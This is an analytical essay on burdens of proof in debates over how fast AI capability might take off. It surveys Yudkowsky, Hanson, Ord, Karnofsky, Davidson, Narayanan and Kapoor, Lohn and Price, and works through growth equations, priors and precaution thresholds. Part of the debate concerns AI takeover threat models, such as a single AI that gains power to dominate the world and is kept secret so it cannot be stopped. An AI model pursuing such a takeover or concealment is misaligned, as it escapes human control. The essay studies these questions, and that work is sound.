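Yudkowsky's main example is a man who, when a reporter asked about his chances in a new lottery, said they were fifty-fifty because either he would win or he wouldn't. The prediction "you won't win" would be right for all but one of the millions of possible combinations, but it sounds overconfident to this man, and he may well demand proof. Yudkowsky thought that "aliens will have no sense of humour" similarly excludes only a very small region of possible minds, though it sounds oddly specific to people, who are used to minds that have one.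 On this account, the burden of proof falls on whoever predicts an outcome within the narrow range, even if everybody finds that range natural.

Yudkowsky then applied the idea to the claim that an AI might go from below human ability to far above it in less than a week. A 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10<sup>15</sup> sequential operations in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. He considered the range between these numbers a fairly small target on the full scale of possible speeds, even though a week and a century seem very different to people. He concluded that an AI that takes off at all will probably do so in less than a week or more than a century, and that if it needs more than a century, a faster AI will overtake it. He called this argument "a pretty naive version of the timescale story".

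A later LessWrong post, *An AI might go from infrahuman to transhuman*, objects that only the either-or claim is an antiprediction, and that predicting less than a week requires a bit of additional evidence. Yudkowsky's remark about a faster AI is meant to supply that evidence. But it assumes that a faster AI is possible and that somebody will build it, which is a large part of what a sceptic doubts.

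There is a deeper problem with being indifferent among timescales. Lottery tickets come in a fixed number of equally likely combinations, so there is only one sensible way to be indifferent among them. Nothing similar is true of durations. Suppose we know only that a takeoff will last between one second and a thousand years. We could treat every year as equally likely, or we could treat every tenfold increase in length as equally likely, as Yudkowsky in effect did:

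| Length of takeoff | Every year equally likely | Every tenfold increase equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a week | 0.002% | 55% |
| A week to a century | 10% | 35% |
| More than a century | 90% | 10% |

Both columns represent ignorance, but the first makes a takeoff of less than a week almost impossible and the second makes it more likely than not. The second result also depends on the shortest duration allowed, and falls from 55% to 32% if that is an hour instead of a second. So anyone making an antiprediction about speed has to argue for one scale over another, based on how AI research works.

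The idea is much more convincing as a claim about where AI will stop. Human ability occupies a small part of the range of possible abilities, and there is no reason to expect evolution to have stopped exactly at the limit. Yudkowsky argued that there is nothing special about human intelligence, and that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors. Chalmers likewise thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper bound. Someone who predicts that AI will rise to human level and stay there is making the more specific claim and should have to defend it. Thorstad does not have this burden, because he doubts that AI will exceed people by orders of magnitude but does not claim that it will stop at human level.

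Yudkowsky's post also explains why he was not impressed by arguments like Hanson's, which multiply small probabilities together. He offered several separate reasons to expect a rapid takeoff, any one of which he thought might be enough. For instance, computers might do the research that makes computers faster, or an AI might suddenly acquire a thousand times as much hardware. If there were three such reasons, each with an independent 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 49%. Like Hanson's calculation, this one depends heavily on independence. If research became steeply harder, all three might fail together. One commenter on the post complained that Yudkowsky kept showing that a rapid takeoff was possible and implying that it was inevitable.

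### Hanson's demand for a core argument

Yudkowsky's post was part of his long debate with Hanson, later reprinted as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). From the start, much of the debate was about who had to prove what. Hanson opened it by describing an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. The company plans to keep the improved tools to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

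Hanson then gave the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools partly in order to build better tools. The team introduced the computer mouse, video conferencing and working hypertext years before most people had heard of them. But it did not take over anything, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because the team lacked a large community of builders and users to supply the many small insights that tools need. He asked why anyone who would doubt UberTool should believe the same story about a small team of AI minds. Yudkowsky answered that the important difference was how quickly a system's output fed back into the system itself. Engelbart's tools helped his team but did not redesign its members' minds.

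Near the end of the debate, in a post called "What Core Argument?", Hanson wrote that there was not much at the core of Yudkowsky's case. As he understood it, a single AI would go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in roughly a week. He guessed that its ability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, which is at least 66 doublings, or one about every two and a half hours. Hanson wanted a strong argument for this because hardly any AI researchers or growth economists expected anything like it, and the usual historical comparisons did not suggest it. He rejected the arguments he had heard.

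One of his objections was mathematical. He argued that it is easy to choose two things that speed each other up, leave everything else out, and get growth that accelerates to infinity. In practice, dozens of factors influence one another, some of them slow things down, and the combined result is usually steady exponential growth. A real foom would need a feedback loop much stronger than all the effects that mute it. He also denied that the flaws in human thinking show that an AI could easily improve on it. He compared this to being able to tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

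Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had the numbers wrong. He expected an AI to take some years to reach a critical point, then gain two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. He claimed that returns would not diminish until some time after human level. He added that scientists spend so much effort on red herrings and silly ideas that correcting such flaws alone would make the thinking part of science at least a thousand times faster. The next day he wrote that his core argument would work just as well if takeoff took two years instead of one week. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that projects had previously kept secrets for two years.

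The concession about two years makes Yudkowsky's burden of proof much lighter. If ability grew by six orders of magnitude over two years, it would double about every five weeks instead of every two and a half hours. That would still be far faster than any growth in economic history, so Hanson could fairly keep asking for evidence. The concession also shows that the two men were often defending defaults about different questions. Yudkowsky had a good case that AI would not stop at human level, but Hanson was asking why it should pass that level so quickly. The claim that human intelligence is nothing special does not settle Hanson's question, because it would be just as true if AI took fifty years to get from human level to superintelligence.

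### The growth equation

To get from feedback to a speed, one needs a model of how much each improvement helps with the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the equation that economists typically use:

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

In the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, A is AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, k sets the overall pace, and r determines how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is hyperbolic.

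When A starts at 1, the solution for any r other than 1 is:

A<sup>1−r</sup> = 1 − (r − 1)kt

If r is above 1, the right-hand side falls to zero at t = 1/((r − 1)k), and A becomes infinite. With k = 1 per year, this happens after 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 years if r = 1.3 and never happens if r = 0.9. The table shows both cases, with exponential growth for comparison.

| Time | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
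| 1 year | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 6.2 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 3 years | 14 | 20 | 2,154 |
| 3.3 years | 18 | 28 | Infinite |

After a year, the three cases are still close enough that they would be hard to tell apart with the usual rough tests of AI progress. Two years later, one is more than a hundred times ahead of the others. Even at r = 0.9, where returns diminish, capability rises about 18-fold in the time the hyperbolic case takes to reach infinity.

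The value of r comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In Ord's notation:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero because the easiest ideas are found first, as in Thorstad's fishing pond analogy.

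Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let A measure how efficiently AI uses computing power. The amount of research labour is then the computing power available, C, multiplied by that efficiency, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ(CA)<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup> = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

If computing power stays fixed, δC<sup>λ</sup> is a constant, and the model reduces to the growth equation with k = δC<sup>λ</sup> and r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, which means that the extra research more efficient AI can do outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

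For example, if λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes research about 62% faster. If β is 0.4, doubling the level of technology cuts percentage growth by about 24% before counting the extra labour. Together, the two effects speed up percentage growth by about 23% with each doubling, and r is 1.3. If β is 0.8, each doubling of technology cuts percentage growth by 43%. The extra labour doesn't quite make up for this, and r is 0.9.

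Thorstad's evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is evidence that β is above zero, which the model already assumes. To rule out hyperbolic growth, he would need to show that β is at least as large as λ once AI does the research. A supporter of the runaway feedback view has to show that β is smaller than λ, and defend the assumption that computing power can stay fixed without slowing experiments.

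Ord notes that this model describes an explosion in efficiency or labour, in which AI can do a human researcher's work ever more cheaply without becoming more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could work on intelligence too. The case for an intelligence explosion still has a gap, because nobody has shown that intelligence itself would follow the same equation.

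### What the equation assumes

Ord's main criticism is that the chosen form of the equation determines much of the result. If improvement follows a power of A, then any growth that is faster than exponential must reach infinity at a fixed date. Economists have no strong reason to assume a power of A, apart from convenience. Ord considers a slightly different equation:

dA/dt = A log A

Under this equation, A grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A is about 168 after two years and over a million after three. Ord suggests that something like this could happen if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of their number. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this form and doubted that anything in a finite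 world could become infinite.

The time needed to reach infinity is the sum of the times needed for each small gain along the way, including gains at levels of capability that no AI has reached. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the equation. Evidence that r is above 1 today still counts in favour of an explosion, and evidence that it is below 1 counts against one, but only to a limited extent.

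The equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles can occur before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite, however large the gains are. Capability can become infinite in a finite period only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into that period.

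An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how this could work. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI running on those computers takes over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years:

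2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4

Now suppose that nobody can design and manufacture a new generation of chips in less than three months. The first four doublings take 3.75 years, as before, but every later one takes three months. After four years computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed rises 16-fold every year.

In this second, more realistic version, growth never becomes infinite. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He expects growth to speed up as AI takes over research and the loop gets shorter, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off as AI approaches some ceiling. He calls growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite "the default". By this he means that when growth does outpace an exponential in a model with realistic generation times, it usually stays finite.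 He does not claim that growth will outpace an exponential.

Steadily rising growth rates are poor evidence that a quantity will become infinite at a finite date. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, someone who knew only the power-law equation would conclude that growth was hyperbolic. But if the pattern continued, capability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year and would remain finite at every later date.

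How people measure capability also matters, though less than one might expect. Ord shows that switching to a logarithmic scale, such as Elo ratings for chess, cannot change whether growth reaches infinity, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Other changes of scale can affect this, such as measuring a system by its success rate instead of the average time between its mistakes. If the system stops making mistakes, the average time between them becomes infinite, but its success rate on the same tasks only reaches 100%. An infinite score of that kind would show only that the system was perfectly reliable at the tasks in the test.

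### What supporters and sceptics still have to show

Neither side's argument depends on capability becoming infinite, and few people think it will. A thousandfold rise in a year would be a fast takeoff by almost anyone's standard, and plain exponential growth would produce it if capability doubled about every five weeks. A sceptic therefore can't rule out a fast takeoff just by proving that growth can't be hyperbolic. Ord likewise warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up of AI research could be dangerous.

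Supporters have a similar problem, because showing that r is above 1 establishes only that growth would accelerate. They still have to show that it would be quick, which also depends on k. In the worked example k was 1 per year. If it were 0.1, capability would still become infinite at r = 1.3, but only after 33 years, and it would take about nine years to triple.

The mathematics therefore does not justify treating a fast takeoff as the default. It does show that runaway feedback needs no exotic assumptions, which meets the burden of production that Good and Chalmers took on. Both sides then need to provide estimates. Supporters need to show that, over a large enough range of capability to matter, the gains from AI labour would outweigh the rising difficulty of research and the loop would be short. Sceptics who confidently predict a gradual takeoff need to say how strong diminishing returns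 are, how long the loop must take, or how low the ceiling is.

Philosophers and outside economists can't supply most of these figures, because AI companies know best how long their development cycles take. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. The companies could do this without taking a position on whether an explosion is likely.

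## The view that probabilities should replace burdens of proof

People who disagree about whether AI takeoff will be fast could each state a probability, explain where it came from and let the others challenge it, instead of arguing over who has to prove what. A court needs a burden of proof because it has to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor. People who only want to know how quickly AI will improve don't need a verdict, so they can leave the question at a probability such as 10% or 40%.

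Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) is the fullest attempt to argue this way about AI. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, whose staff had written most of the technical reports he relied on. He forecast when transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, would arrive, rather than how long a takeoff would last. He put the chance of its arrival at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Those forecasts are out of date, since they predate most of the systems on which people now base their expectations, but his method still works and can be applied to takeoff speed.

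### Turning "too wild" into a number

Karnofsky noticed that many people found his forecasts too wild to accept without very strong arguments. He called this a reasonable first reaction and said he had shared it. He suspected that the reaction usually comes from viewing the claim in a simple way that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, if a founder says their startup will be the next Google, a listener may think of the millions of startups that never came close and start from a low prior. The founder can then explain what makes this company different. To raise a prior of one in a million to a 10% chance, that explanation needs a likelihood ratio of about 111,000.

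Karnofsky then looked for the priors that might explain the reaction to his own claims. The prior that had troubled him most concerned the idea that this could be the most important century in history. He thought that transformative AI, if it came, had at least a 50% chance of soon ending humanity's position as the main force in world events. If that happened, he saw at least a 50% chance that whatever took over could create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years. Combined with a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100, these figures give about a 33% chance that humanity loses its position and a 17% chance of both outcomes. He concluded that the present century had a 15–30% chance of being the most important of all, depending on what one means by "important".

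A sceptic can reply that there are a great many centuries and only one can be the most important. Depending on when humanity began, and assuming that its future is as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 of them. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there are tens of millions. Karnofsky answered that people alive now would then be among the very earliest humans, which makes their time less ordinary. He thought humanity might well launch a galaxy-wide civilisation at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each of them a chance of about one in 1,000. The choice between these priors makes an enormous difference to the evidence he needs:

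| Prior for this century | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 15% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | About 1.8 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 18,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 180 |

Karnofsky accepted that even the most favourable of these left his estimate roughly a hundred times higher than the prior, and so left him with a burden of proof. To narrow the gap, he pointed out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that growth at the present rate can't continue for more than about another 80 centuries. These are good reasons to think the period is unusual, but someone in 1900 could have said much the same. The low prior also applies to the claim that this century is the most important, which is stronger than the claim about AI because several centuries could each contain a revolution as large as the industrial one.

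Economic growth suggests a different prior. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about 200 years, and transformative AI might raise that to 100% or more. Karnofsky thought this was a fair reason to doubt very early arrival dates, including 2036. He answered that growth has accelerated over the long run, and that one Open Philanthropy projection of this trend reached explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He didn't offer the projection as a forecast, because its model doesn't handle sudden changes such as the industrial revolution well, but he thought it weakened the case for a high burden of proof.

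He also considered the complaint that enthusiasts have always said advanced AI was imminent. A review of past forecasts found one main period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. If so, there has been roughly one period of failed predictions about human-level AI, which is too little evidence to justify heavily discounting every later prediction.

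### A prior from years of effort

The most exact of Karnofsky's priors comes from Davidson (2021), *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Davidson asked what someone should expect if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and later learned only how much effort had gone into the field and whether it had produced artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

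A simple answer uses Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success and initially assumes that every possible value of that chance is equally likely. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance over 16 years. But it also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, which are unreasonably high estimates for such an ambitious project.

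Davidson therefore let the first-year chance be 1/N, with N open to argument. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success in the next year after n years of failure is 1/(N + n). The chance of failure is then (N + n − 1)/(N + n) in the next year, (N + n)/(N + n + 1) in the year after, and so on. Multiplying these fractions over m years cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator:

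Chance of m more failures = (N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1)

Subtracting this from 1 gives:

Chance of success within m more years = m / (n + m + N − 1)

The model also gives even odds of success within the first N − 1 years, so choosing N amounts to saying how long the project looked likely to take at the start. For someone at the end of 2021 who wants the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, n is 65 and m is 15:

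| N | Time to even odds, as seen from 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 19% |
| 50 | 49 years | 12% |
| 100 | 99 years | 8% |
| 300 | 299 years | 4% |
| 1,000 | 999 years | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 2,999 years | 0.5% |

Davidson's own calculations start a year earlier and give almost the same results. They show that the record of failure gives a sceptic little support. With N at 300, 65 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 365. A 1% chance by 2036 requires an N of about 1,400, which means assuming in 1956 that AGI would probably take some 1,400 years. "They have been trying for decades" doesn't justify a figure that low, because nearly all of the scepticism comes from that starting assumption.

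The choice of N now plays the role that the burden of proof did. Davidson based his choice on four groups of past cases. He first listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, in a median time of 75 years. Because he had picked successes, he adjusted for that and arrived at a cautious estimate of 1 in 300. Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that he thought N should be above 130. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, though he doubted that they resemble AGI. He also checked that the method would not predict an absurd number of other breakthroughs. He chose a central value of 300 and a range of 100 to 1,000, but called all of these arguments fairly weak and said that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

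Davidson's estimate also depends on how effort is measured. Research staff and computing power were growing quickly, so the years up to 2036 would contain a large share of all the effort ever made. His central estimate was 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researcher-years, and 15% counting computing power. His overall estimate, which combines these approaches, was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

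A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong explanation of the model, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial" and that giving one a probability makes no sense. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenience, since the same mathematics describes a spread of guesses about the total time AGI would take, and anyone can ask themselves how long they would have guessed. This seems right, but it also shows how much the result depends on the guess.

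A more serious weakness is that the model leaves out AI's progress. If AGI still doesn't exist at the end of 2026, the model with N = 100 gives an 8.2% chance of it arriving in the following 15 years, down from 8.4% five years earlier. AI advanced greatly in those five years, but the model counts them only as five more failures. Davidson acknowledged this and meant the result as a starting point to adjust using other evidence.

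The probability of a fast takeoff is harder to estimate by counting past failures. A takeoff can't be fast or slow until AI reaches roughly human level, so the sixty years without an intelligence explosion don't count as failures. The estimate therefore depends entirely on the starting probability, and that depends on which past technologies or growth spurts resemble a takeoff. Someone who puts a fast takeoff at 5% should be able to name those cases and should say which measure of speed they mean.

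### Whether the numbers mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that such probabilities make guesses seem more authoritative than they are. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is about the risk that AI will cause human extinction, but its argument also applies to takeoff speed. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can use the frequency of similar past events, as car insurers do, or a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. The third way is personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Forecasters of extinction by AI have to rely on personal judgment because there are no close precedents and there is no theory.

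Their best evidence is a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about such risks, but few people changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. The estimates of an expert at the 75th percentile and a forecaster at the 25th differed by a factor of at least 100.

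Track records can't show whom to trust either, at least for very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If events of every likelihood were equally common, detecting the difference would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The problem is less severe for takeoff speed, because the disputed probabilities are mostly between 1% and 50%. But a good record of forecasting elections still wouldn't show that someone can predict a takeoff.

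Molly Hickman, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), replied that people who refuse to give probabilities make forecasts anyway. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, but they also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much. A number would make such a claim easier to check and would let other people see how much the estimate changes with new evidence. On Metaculus, the forecasting site where Hickman worked, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, after news outlets had published confident and contradictory opinions for months.

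The Ukraine case helps Hickman only moderately, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones and don't object in principle to putting a probability on a unique event, but they argue that nobody currently has the evidence to do it well enough to justify costly laws. Hickman's stronger point is that forecasts of near-term progress test the beliefs behind long-term forecasts. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how quickly AI improves, others have a reason to discount that person's view of takeoff.

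*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander, defends these probabilities on more general grounds. Alexander argues that a probability isn't supposed to show how much a person knows. Someone should give a 50% chance of heads both to a fair coin and to a coin they know is biased, if they don't know which way. People who want to know how much thought or evidence lies behind a number can ask. Alexander adds that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. People find that absurd, he argues, because they know quite a lot, for example that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

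The 50% claim works for a coin, which has two sides, but for takeoff it has the same problem as Yudkowsky's antiprediction about speed. A fast takeoff gets 50% if the only alternative is "anything else", but a third if gradual takeoff and no takeoff count as separate alternatives. Alexander is still right that ignorance doesn't justify a probability near zero.

Critics accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of treating "unknowable" as if it meant "low". A reader commenting on their essay asked why governments should look for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but not also for policies that help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a footnote that "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric", because people who cite high estimates are using them to justify restrictions on freedom. A government should be able to justify those restrictions to the people who bear them. This burden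 on action is coherent, and accepting it doesn't require believing that the risk is small. But it doesn't support their further claim that restrictions would probably make things worse, which is a forecast about the same poorly understood future and needs its own evidence.

Existing data won't settle the question in the sceptics' favour either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction. But that estimate would describe current AI, and people are worried about future systems.

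### Separating ignorance from chance

Other critics would keep the numbers but use more than one. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, so you know that at least one side in six has a star and as many as four could. Lohn calls the 1/6 the Belief in a star and the 4/6 its Plausibility. If you went only by the sides you had seen, you might instead give the single figure of 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance, and it shrinks as you see more sides.

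An expert can report the same three things about a catastrophe: the weight of evidence for it, the weight of evidence against it, and the share that is simply unknown. These add up to 1. Lohn obtains a probability by dividing the evidence for by the total evidence on both sides, so very different states of knowledge can produce the same 25%:

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Probability | Plausibility |
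|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

The expert in the top row knows a great deal and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely, while the second expert knows almost nothing and can rule out very little. If the second expert's evidence for catastrophe rose from 0.001 to 0.002, with the unknown share shrinking to match, the probability would jump from 25% to 40%. A policymaker who heard only "25%" would not know that one estimate was much less stable than the other.

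Lohn applies this to a study in which worried experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% and sceptics put it at 0.1%. In principle, both groups could see equally little evidence for a catastrophe, at 0.0005, and differ because the sceptics think they have strong evidence against it. Two people arguing about takeoff speed could be in the same position. Neither has much direct evidence for a fast takeoff, but one thinks the history of technology is good evidence against it, while the other thinks that history is hardly evidence at all.

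The method has its own problems, several of which Lohn admits. Suppose two independent experts say they are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each estimate is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, a standard combination rule gives about 4%. Other rules give different answers, and some produce paradoxes. The experts also still have to put numbers on things they don't know. Lohn mainly aims to communicate risk better, and he doesn't promise more accurate forecasts.

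Ordinary probability can also express some of this. Davidson's model has a further setting for how firmly someone holds their starting estimate. Two people may both begin by giving AGI a yearly chance of 1 in 100. After 50 years of failed attempts, the one who held that estimate very firmly has lowered it only to 1 in 105, while the one who held it very loosely has lowered it to 1 in 600. Lohn accepts that such distributions are better than a single figure, but objects that analysts can rarely justify the structure they impose. For a dispute over takeoff speed, it may be enough to ask people how much a given piece of evidence would change their estimates. Their answers reveal most of the difference between a firm 10% and a loose one without new mathematics.

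Lohn's approach also doesn't support treating ignorance as a reason to relax. He notes that a large unknown share may produce alarmingly high Plausibility figures and so justify more aggressive policy. Belief and Plausibility don't determine a decision by themselves, so whether to adopt such a policy also depends on the downsides of acting.

### What happens to the burden

Stating priors removes one kind of burden, because a person who has to give a probability can't win by keeping quiet. Someone who says 50% needs a reason as much as someone who says 1%. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, make this point by distinguishing between having evidence for a view and having to present it. When people only want the truth, each should hold beliefs in proportion to the evidence, and there is no reason to excuse one side from having evidence.

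The duty to present evidence, however, can fall more heavily on one side. Someone who denies that dinosaurs are extinct will have to explain why, while nobody asks for proof that they are. Aijaz and colleagues think that such uneven duties are common even among people who care only about truth, because they save time. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) likewise defends a model of burdens adapted from law as useful in ordinary conversation. A researcher who puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 90% when colleagues put it at 5% can expect to be asked for evidence first, but this doesn't make the 5% estimate correct.

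The burden on belief also survives, in the choice of prior. Karnofsky and his critics can still argue over whether to start from one in ten million or one in a thousand, and Davidson's readers over whether N is 100 or 1,000. These arguments are better than one about whose claim is extraordinary, because each side can explain the basis for its number and the other can look for mistakes. Using probabilities shows how large the burden is, but doesn't settle which past cases to use.

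Probabilities also leave open how much evidence people should want before they act. Some sceptics told Karnofsky, in effect, to come back when a mature field of experts had reached a consensus. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky answered that no such field existed and that there might not be time to wait for one. He also distrusted any rule that would lead people to dismiss the most important century even if they were living in it. This is a weak argument about what to believe, because if one century in a thousand is the most important, people who always assume that theirs isn't will be right 999 times. But Karnofsky was mainly arguing that the one mistake could do more harm than all the false alarms, and he was willing to accept "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" to avoid it.

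## The view that unequal stakes decide who must prove what

Karnofsky was willing to risk false alarms because missing the real event could be much worse. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) turned this kind of reasoning into a general rule that the worse a failure would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was writing about human extinction, but his rule also applies to a fast takeoff if one would make disaster more likely.

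Price was replying to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to the harms AI does now. He argued that the two sides carry unequal burdens of proof, because wrongly dismissing the danger would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. In his view, people who raise the alarm need only show that the chance of catastrophe is not negligible, while people who want to dismiss it have to be extremely sure. He did not claim that AI will cause a catastrophe.

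His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the seals on its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, the company's managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 launches, but engineers at the agency estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 100, the launch would very probably have gone well, so nobody could have shown that it was likely to fail. NASA should still have heeded the warning, partly because waiting for warmer weather would have meant giving up so little. Precautions against a fast takeoff vary much more in how much people would have to give up.

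### How large a chance justifies a precaution

Suppose that a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and would avert a share e of the loss. Doing nothing has an expected loss of pL. Taking the precaution costs C for certain and leaves an expected loss of p(1 − e)L, so it is worth taking if:

C + p(1 − e)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL, which gives the decision threshold:

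p > C / (eL)

Suppose the loss is 100. If preparing for the disaster costs 1 and would avert half the loss, the threshold is 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2%. If halting AI development costs 20 and would also avert half the loss, its threshold is 40%. The table shows how much evidence two people would need to support each measure.

| Measure | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed from a 1% prior | Likelihood ratio needed from a 10% prior |
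|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing | 2% | About 2 | None |
| Halting | 40% | 66 | 6 |

Someone who gives the disaster a 10% chance should therefore prepare but not halt. Whether the advocates of precaution have met their burden of proof depends on which precaution they want. The threshold for halting is even higher for a society that has already prepared. Preparation leaves a loss of only 50, so a halt that averts half of that saves 25 if the disaster happens. Giving up 20 to halt is then worthwhile only if the disaster is at least 80% likely.

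These thresholds apply to the probability of disaster, which is lower than the probability of a fast takeoff unless every fast takeoff would end in disaster. If only half would, and the precautions help only in those cases, a fast takeoff has to be at least 4% likely to justify preparing and 80% likely to justify halting.

Price's own figure is far lower. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and treats this as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species. That may be a sensible target for safety, but it can't be the threshold for every precaution. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10 million, a halt that averted half the loss would be justified only if the loss were at least 20 million times the harm done by the halt. If the loss is the death of all eight billion people, the halt could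 do no more harm than 400 deaths would.

It is also hard for a sceptic to show that a risk falls below a very low threshold. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the calculation is sound. Suppose a sceptic's argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is about 0.05%, or 500 times the sceptic's figure. This is too high for Price's aviation standard but well below the 2% needed to justify preparing in the example. The sceptic can therefore win the argument about many actual policies without proving that disaster is nearly impossible.

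### The same calculation in a criminal court

Some legal theorists derive the standard of proof for a conviction in this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains, a court that wants to minimise the expected cost of its mistakes should convict when:

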